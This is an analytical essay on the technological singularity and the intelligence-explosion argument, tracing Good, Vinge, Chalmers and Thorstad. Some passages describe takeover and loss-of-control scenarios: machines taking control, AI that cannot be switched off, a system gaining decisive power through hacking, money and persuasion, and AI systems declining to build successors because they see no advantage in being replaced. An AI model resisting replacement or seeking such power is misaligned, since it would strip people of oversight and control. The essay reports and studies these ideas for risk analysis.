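# The technological singularity as a concept for thinking about AI risk

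## The word and the claims it carries

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, in most versions artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so quickly or thoroughly that the past is no longer a useful guide. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied the name to the idea in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The word has since appeared in much of the debate about AI risk, which is the chance that advanced AI will seriously harm humanity.

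Someone who says that the singularity is near may mean that technology improves faster every decade, that machines will soon design their own successors, or that nobody can know what the world will look like in thirty years. Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Where the word comes from

Accounts of the term usually start with *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir published by the American Mathematical Society. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it after his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of modern computing, died in February 1957. In it, he recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

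Later writers have relied heavily on that single sentence. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter by the futurist David Wood, presents it as von Neumann's own words. But Ulam wrote only that a conversation "centered on" the subject, and he did not record which of the two men supplied the word "singularity". In a letter about the first draft, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence also does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993) acknowledged this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarking that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

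Later writers took two images from the word's technical uses. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value grows without limit. Take 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T a fixed date in the future, both in years. One year before T the value is 1, a tenth of a year before it is 10, a hundredth of a year before it is 100, and at T itself there is no value at all. (Ulam's "essential singularity" is a narrower term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Whether either man meant it so strictly is anyone's guess.)

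The other image comes from physics. The equations of general relativity give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. No light or other information returns from the region around that centre, and physicists call the region's boundary the event horizon. In a 1983 magazine column, Vinge wrote that the transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Danaylov, 2012, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*).

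These images imply different things. Growth toward infinity may be perfectly predictable, since anyone who knows the formula 1/(T − t) can calculate its value at every moment before T. A horizon hides what lies behind it, but nothing has to become infinite there.

Three writers gave the word most of its meaning. The British statistician I. J. Good, who never used it, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could also design better machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge defined the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, the point at which "our models must be discarded". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. Kurzweil described a coming period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would transform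 human life irreversibly.

### Three schools and nine senses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown tired of hearing people treat these ideas as one. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, he sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

The core claim of Kurzweil's Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates, but people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The school's strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when technologies, including AI, will arrive.

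Yudkowsky attributed the Event Horizon school to Vinge. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and the school's core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past and be far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as capable can predict a superhuman mind, so the future after such minds are created is absolutely unpredictable. By the same reasoning, to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, one would have to play chess at its level.

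Yudkowsky named Good and himself as advocates of the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can help produce technology that raises it further. In the strong version, this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces minds vastly more powerful than ours before reaching any physical limit.

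Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such forecast, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that it is wrong, because progress would depart from the old curve once faster minds took over the research. The remaining conflict, between the strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims, is milder, and Yudkowsky did not spell it out. A forecast of an explosion concerns how fast and how far AI will improve, not what it will then do, so the two claims conflict only if "absolutely unpredictable" is taken literally.

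His scheme classifies claims better than it classifies people. Danaylov objects that Vinge belongs as much to the Intelligence Explosion school as to the Event Horizon, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports the objection. In it, Vinge describes the essence of the Singularity first as "the superhumanity" and later as "the intellectual runaway", not as unpredictability.

A fuller inventory came from Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

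- accelerating change
- technology that speeds up the development of better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, such as posthuman or artificial successors to humanity
- a complexity disaster, in which a more and more interconnected world pays off better and better until it becomes unstable
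- an inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time

The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of the first item, since it marks the end of acceleration. Sandberg found few if any defenders of infinite progress, but he regretted that the word "singularity" still makes people think of a literal infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He also found that writers disagreed about whether the change would begin with one AI system or small group, or spread through the whole economy, whether it would run on the timescale of computers or of history, and whether the word referred to an event or to a long trend.

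Some authors deal with this surplus by picking one meaning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion), and used only the core sense. Wood instead combined several claims in one definition. Transpolitica defines the Singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes at most about a decade, and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. Under such a definition, someone who expects superintelligence to arrive over forty years does not expect a singularity.

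Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrowed a template from an earlier volume of essays, in which a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and lead to a fundamental break in human history. The template is useful mostly because a speaker who has to name the quantity, whether transistors per chip, economic output or the general intelligence of machines, can no longer switch from one to another.

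### Basic notions

Capability is what an AI system can do, measured on tasks such as proving a theorem, repairing a program or planning a delivery route. It differs from power, which is the ability to make things happen in the world. In *The Singularity* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012), the legal philosopher John Danaher pointed out that a machine could in principle be extremely intelligent but have no power, for instance because its makers had sealed it off. One of the main disputes about AI risk is whether such containment could last.

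Human-level AI is AI about as capable as a person across the whole range of intellectual work, not just in one narrow field such as chess. The definition depends on which person is used for comparison. Chalmers used the average human, and called a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers suggested that it should exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much lower standard in a 1997 definition that Danaylov quotes, requiring an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills.

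These definitions seem to presuppose that intelligence is one thing, which some researchers deny. Chalmers answers, and Danaher accepts, that the argument needs only some capacity that can amplify itself and that goes together with other practically important capacities, such as the ability to do science.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. The definition includes a laboratory whose AI systems help its staff build the next generation, even though the phrase suggests a lone machine rewriting its own code. Recursive self-improvement is an intelligence explosion only if it is strong enough to carry AI rapidly far past human ability.

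Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that an intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to become a thousand times greater, while one that doubled every two years would need about twenty. Whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on the measure. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 and then to 4 adds more each time, so it accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage rate stays the same. Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, is a much stronger assumption.

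### The six claims

The word "singularity" covers six separate claims. For each claim, the right-hand column of the table describes a future in which only that claim is true. Where a description leaves something out, the reader can assume steady progress over many decades, AI research done by humans, no superintelligence, roughly accurate forecasts, and people in charge.

| Claim | What it asserts | A future in which it alone is true |
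|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Technological progress gets faster as time goes on. | Each decade brings more new drugs, materials and machines than the last, because more people work in research. |
| Feedback | AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. | AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but good ideas grow scarcer just as fast, and progress keeps its old pace. |
| Speed | The decisive rise in AI capability takes months or a few years, not decades. | AI improves at the rate it always has, but the range of human ability proves so narrow that AI crosses it in a year, then levels off near the top. |
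| Height | AI comes to far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. | After three centuries of even progress, human engineers build a superintelligence that obeys its operators and changes the world much as forecasters expected. |
| Unpredictability | People living before the turning point cannot foresee what life after it will be like. | Modest AI tools disturb markets and politics in so many interacting ways that every long-range forecast fails, though people still make the decisions. |
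| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems or the course of events they drive. | Over eighty years, and in plain view, governments and firms hand power grids and payments to mediocre AI systems until nobody can switch them off without disaster. |

Some of these futures are far-fetched, perhaps most of all the one with an obedient and unsurprising superintelligence. They show only that no claim follows from another by logic alone, so each link needs its own argument. Formal models also separate the claims. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly with time t, as a + bt. The machines start far below us and eventually pass us, but their progress never accelerates. He also reports a model of ordinary markets, with no superhuman mind, in which supply and demand adjust to each other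 in rounds. For some supply and demand curves, small errors in a forecaster's knowledge grow exponentially, making prediction hopeless beyond a certain time.

A person can also be much more confident in some of the claims than in others. Danaher put the probability of greater-than-human AI at about 0.75 but declined to give one for an intelligence explosion. He also thought a highly competent AI of this kind would more likely than not have goals opposed to ours, but that is a separate question, which none of the six claims settles.

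Writers combined these claims before the word "singularity" was in common use. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whom Transpolitica quotes, expected thinking machines to sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and eventually to take control. His prediction contains a rudimentary feedback claim, along with the claims about speed, height and loss of control. All six claims appear in the first pages of Vinge's 1993 essay. He begins by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century, and within a few paragraphs he describes a runaway "beyond any hope of control". A reader can accept his opening claim and still ask for an argument for each step from there to the runaway.

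## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is about how brains store and recall meanings, which Good thought engineers would have to understand before they could build an artificial mind. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning. It starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest can be summarized as four premises and a conclusion.

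1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good skipped a step on the way to premise 3. His definition implies that the machine can design better machines than any person can, but not that it can design machines better than itself. Chalmers supplied the missing step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since the ultraintelligent machine can design something better than that best machine, it can also design something better than itself. The definition also has a smaller gap, because it compares the machine with one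 person at a time. Teams design computers, and a machine that outdid every individual engineer might still design worse computers than a large team, at least until somebody made enough copies of it.

Premise 1 assumes a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, which is already a superintelligence. Good therefore took the height claim for granted in the first machine and argued only about what would come afterwards. He supported this assumption with a cost estimate. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had applied the same reasoning to more levels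 of intelligence. He argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that.

### What Good left open

In the 1965 paper, Good did not estimate how long a machine would need to design its successor or how much better the successor would be. He also did not describe the shape of the growth, and his words fit both improvement by a constant percentage and improvement that keeps speeding up. He was a little more definite in the 1962 chapter, where he used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed and expected fields such as medicine to make "giant strides every month".

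Good set no limit on prediction and was willing to forecast. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century. He did write that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use in their designs, but no step of his argument depends on those remarks.

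Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends his quotation before this proviso, and Good omitted it when he repeated the claim at the end of the paper. The proviso applies only to the claim about the last invention. The explosion does not require control, because a series of disobedient machines would also satisfy all four premises. The proviso also leaves part of the problem of control to the machine, which has to tell its makers how to control it.

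From early on, Good predicted an explosion without assuming it would turn out well. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture for IBM, he wrote that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". The 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Two pages later, Good put the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative.

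### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in stages so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which stage fails. In his premises, "AI" means human-level AI or better, "AI+" is AI beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
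- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but he did not include it in the argument. His conclusion therefore supports the claims about feedback and height much more strongly than the claim about speed, which requires a timescale of months or a few years.

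Chalmers gave two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and a good enough emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers object that an emulation might lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has an inner life.

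The extension premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if improving it easily yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI systems, is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of ourselves. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence without that knowledge, by a route quite different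 from the human one.

Amplification is Good's loop, in which each system creates the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system and AI₀ its creator. Chalmers needs every system in the series to exceed its creator by at least some fixed amount, which he suggested treating as a ratio, such as 10 per cent. The *proportionality thesis* guarantees this. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₀, it can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than anything AI₀ could have designed. AI₀ designed AI₁, so the system AI₁ designs will be more intelligent than AI₁, and the same reasoning applies to that system.

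In the qualification "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money, and motivational ones. People might lose interest in building AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might decline to build successors because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw no advantage in being replaced. Good had encountered this last possibility in a science fiction story, and replied that a selfish machine could still improve itself bit by bit. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason for the explosion to fail, but not inevitable. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent AI+, they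 agreed that it would not, because a ban would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

The argument would be trivial if defeaters included everything that could go wrong. The falsity of the proportionality thesis, for example, is not a defeater. If that thesis is false, the systems lack the necessary capacity, and the amplification premise fails even without defeaters such as war or legal restrictions.

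### Gains that compound and gains that die away

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats Good's argument as a question about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Small differences in that gain have very large effects. Chalmers gave the example of a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to an increase of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares that series with two others, all starting from an intelligence of 1.

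| Generations | Every gain is 10 per cent | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent ... | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

If each generation gains 10 per cent, intelligence after n generations is 1.1^n times its starting level. It grows without limit and passes 100 times that level at generation 49. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each generation, the total is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.214 however many generations follow. After two generations, intelligence is 1.21 times its starting level in the first case and about 1.16 times in the second.

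The right-hand column divides the original 10 per cent by the number of the generation. These gains also shrink, but slowly enough that the total has no upper limit. Even so, a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. An argument for an explosion therefore has to show that growth would be fast enough to matter, and showing that it has no limit does not establish this.

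The columns contain no dates, so converting generations into years requires the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Forty-nine rounds take about half a century if each lasts a year, or about four years if each lasts a month. Chalmers expected short generations because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than neurons, but this is an extra assumption that does not follow from the proportionality thesis.

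The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. This is mathematically correct, and the middle column shows an example. Chalmers replied that his argument already excludes such series, because it defines each generation as exceeding the last by at least a fixed amount. The reply answers the logical objection, but the argument then depends on whether such generations will exist. Chalmers accepted this. He thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

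### The burden of proof

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later focused on the growth assumption. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes the strong hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average human's by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

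Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on the hypothesis. Sustained, accelerating growth of the kind it predicts is rare, so it starts with a low probability, and a few suggestive considerations cannot raise that very far. Many things grow fast for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100, so a forecast that extended the earlier curve would have been badly wrong.

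The burden of proof depends on the strength of the claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper answering recent philosophical critics, defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This version of the hypothesis needs much less evidence because it doesn't specify growth by orders of magnitude. Those who expect growth to stop near human-level intelligence also have a burden of proof. Chalmers remarked that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach, or come close to, the highest possible intelligence. Thorstad's point holds against anyone confident of a thousandfold increase, but it gives no particular reason to expect progress to end at human level.

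### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, much as fish get harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that cleverer researchers face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder no matter who is looking for them. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes a large one when repeated over many rounds of self-improvement.

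There is good evidence that research productivity is falling, but it does not show that progress slows. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, through most of the eighteenfold decline in productivity, because companies kept adding researchers and money. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, pointed out that, in general, improvement can accelerate even while each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, if the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty.

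Suppose that each generation of AI takes 20 per cent more research work than the one before. If each generation also does research 30 per cent faster than its predecessor, every round takes about 8 per cent less time than the last. If each generation is only 10 per cent faster, every round takes about 9 per cent longer. Human research fields cannot easily speed themselves up this way, since a better drug does not produce more chemists. A better AI system can itself do AI research, so AI might differ from drugs and crops. Whether it does has to be measured, and Thorstad's examples from other fields cannot settle the question. He acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity.

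Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that improving AI might stay easy for some time. Engineers could simplify an emulated brain once they had one, feed a system far more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but thinks they prove little. He notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from improving emulations, and that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which "has only taken us so far". He dismisses the library too quickly, because no one has read more than a tiny fraction of it, and a system that had absorbed all of it could connect facts now known only to specialists who never meet. But Thorstad is right that one large gain of this kind does not show that the next will be as large.

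### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with many parts runs no faster than its slowest part allows. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing but the last tenth cannot shrink at all, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Some parts of AI research also look hard to speed up. Somebody has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity, and even a brilliant design does not shorten physical steps such as the setting of concrete.

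This is a serious objection to the speed claim, and believers in an explosion have often passed over it. It weakens the other claims less. Thorstad first writes that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth and later concludes that one is enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but the example supports only the first statement. Research that runs ten times faster still does a decade's work in a year. Researchers can also work on removing a bottleneck, and AI systems would have good reason to start with it. Some improvements, such as a better training algorithm, can run on existing chips, though testing the algorithm may use scarce computing time.

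Physical limits seem harder to overcome. Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it hotter, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects interfere with them. Thorstad infers that any path to better AI will "eventually" be limited by resources or the laws of physics.

Chalmers agrees, and so did Good, up to a point. In 1962 Good considered a ceiling on intelligence that would leave machines "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work, but he judged it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The argument depends on where the limit lies. The end of shrinking transistors limits one route to faster computing, but it is little evidence of how intelligent a system could be with the computing power that physics permits. Nobody has derived a ceiling close to human ability from physics.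 Physical limits do rule out endless growth, so Chalmers required only a finite number of generations. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, 49 rounds of 10 per cent growth are enough, even if the proportionality thesis fails in the fiftieth.

### Small returns from large inputs

Thorstad's next objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvements in performance. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which hardly anyone would claim. If intelligence grows this much more slowly than its inputs,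 exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one anywhere on the scale. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each time. Chalmers noticed that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

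The figures about chess and weather do not refute the proportionality thesis, but its defenders cannot simply choose a scale that suits them. Thorstad asks them for a measure that shows steady exponential gains and also supports the rest of their argument. The most important measure for the loop is how much further AI research a given improvement in AI makes possible, and a chess rating has little to do with that. Computing power is also only one input, since better algorithms can achieve more with the same chips.

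### Design ability and intelligence

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with one historical example. He wrote that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that a single early case cannot show whether the relationship holds later. He also objects that the example conflates design ability with intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater design ability.

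Chalmers can answer the charge of confusion with the version of his argument that requires only a self-amplifying capacity, which need not be intelligence. Programming ability might be such a capacity, if better programmers create systems that program proportionately better. This version depends on whether skill at making AI systems produces systems with more of that skill, not on whether Turing was more intelligent than his colleagues.

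The revised argument is valid, but its only evidence was the Turing example, which still fails. Thorstad points out that Turing's machines had no evident design ability of their own, and that one could just as well call the gap between Turing and the average person enormous.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences used a parallel argument to show how much evidence Good's argument needs. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching. A "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain eventually stops the improvement. AI designers, unlike teachers, can increase the capacity of the system they are working on, but this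 is a fact about engineering that Good's four premises do not include.

### Which premises survive

Thorstad mostly does not challenge Good's premise that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, and the argument could start instead from a system only slightly better than its makers. The premise that designing machines is intellectual work holds for algorithms and chip layouts, but less well for AI development as a whole, which also needs factories, electricity and time-consuming experiments.

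Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one holds for at least one step. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing research productivity may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and the first improvements to a new technology are usually the easiest.

Good's argument is incomplete because no one has established its premise that the process repeats. That premise is true only if returns hold up over enough generations, and neither side has shown whether they would or would instead fall quickly. Thorstad argues that defenders of an explosion have not met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is physically impossible, and he is right on the evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offered. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion is therefore too strong.

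### A short burst

Thorstad disputes the claim that growth would be sustained. In the comments under the forum summary, one reader asked why it had to be, since a few days of explosion might be enough. The reply defending the paper was that a singularity is supposed to be a break in history. Acceleration that soon ended would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The reply granted that one or two sudden leaps could also produce a break, but said that relying on them means giving up on recursive self-improvement. The reader answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate, however long the growth lasts after that.

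The answer is a fair reading of the classical hypothesis, but the reader's threshold is more useful for safety. Suppose the first generation doubles the capacity for AI research and each later gain is half the one before, so that the gains are 100, 50, 25 per cent and so on. Returns diminish and capacity levels off at about 4.8 times the starting point, so this would not be a singularity in Thorstad's sense. But if the series started at the level of the best human researchers and finished in a few months, the people checking AI systems would still face systems much more capable than themselves, with safety methods they had tested only on weaker ones.

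Having more AI systems, or faster ones, can add to such a burst without any further rise in intelligence. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its algorithms were near their limit. One of the forum commenters argued that it may be impossible to show that AI systems will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but that supplying orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would matter almost as much in practice.

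Even a significant burst of growth would not necessarily be catastrophic. Thorstad argues that the best-known case for existential risk, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies on growth so fast and so large that one system gains decisive power over everyone else. If AI systems emerge more slowly, rivals have time to compete and humanity has time to react. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to show that hacking, money and persuasion would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, which he thinks is hard to do. If the danger is distant, safety work done now may not suit the technology that exists by then, though this concern does not apply to a burst that begins soon.

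## Vinge's limit on prediction and Kurzweil's exponential growth

Good described how machines would improve but left open how much people could know beforehand about the world those machines would make. Vinge took up that question in his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. He quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and remarked that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

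### Four routes and a date

Good wrote about a machine. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

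Vinge called work on networks and human-computer links "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because it starts from a human mind that already works. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he was sure only that people should consider it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved a habit of deadly competition, which a creature built from scratch might not have.

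All the routes except biology depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge inferred from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of the end of 2026, that period has not ended.

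Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong about the singularity. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines that never became conscious. Progress would end, though people would probably regard the period as a golden age.

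### What "our models must be discarded" can mean

Vinge used an analogy to support his claim of a break. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. But Vinge thought speed was the less important difference, and he called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman". A dog's mind run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life would probably never arrive at a human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would have kinds of thoughts that humans could not have, however fast they were able to think.

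Vinge wrote that once such minds arrive, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had felt this first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was still drawing on Vinge in 2026. Vinge's claim can mean at least three things, and chess is a convenient test because programs now play it far better than people do.

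| People cannot predict ... | In chess | With a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| what a smarter agent will do | True of most moves, but not of forced ones. | Probably true of most of its designs and plans. |
| what the outcome will be | False if the program plays to win. | Depends on whether people know its goals and its power. |
| anything at all | False. The rules still hold. | False wherever people know a limit that it cannot break. |

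The Deep Blue argument in the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that a weaker player cannot always foresee the program's moves, since anyone who could would also be able to play them. But even a beginner can foresee some moves, for example when the program has only one legal move.

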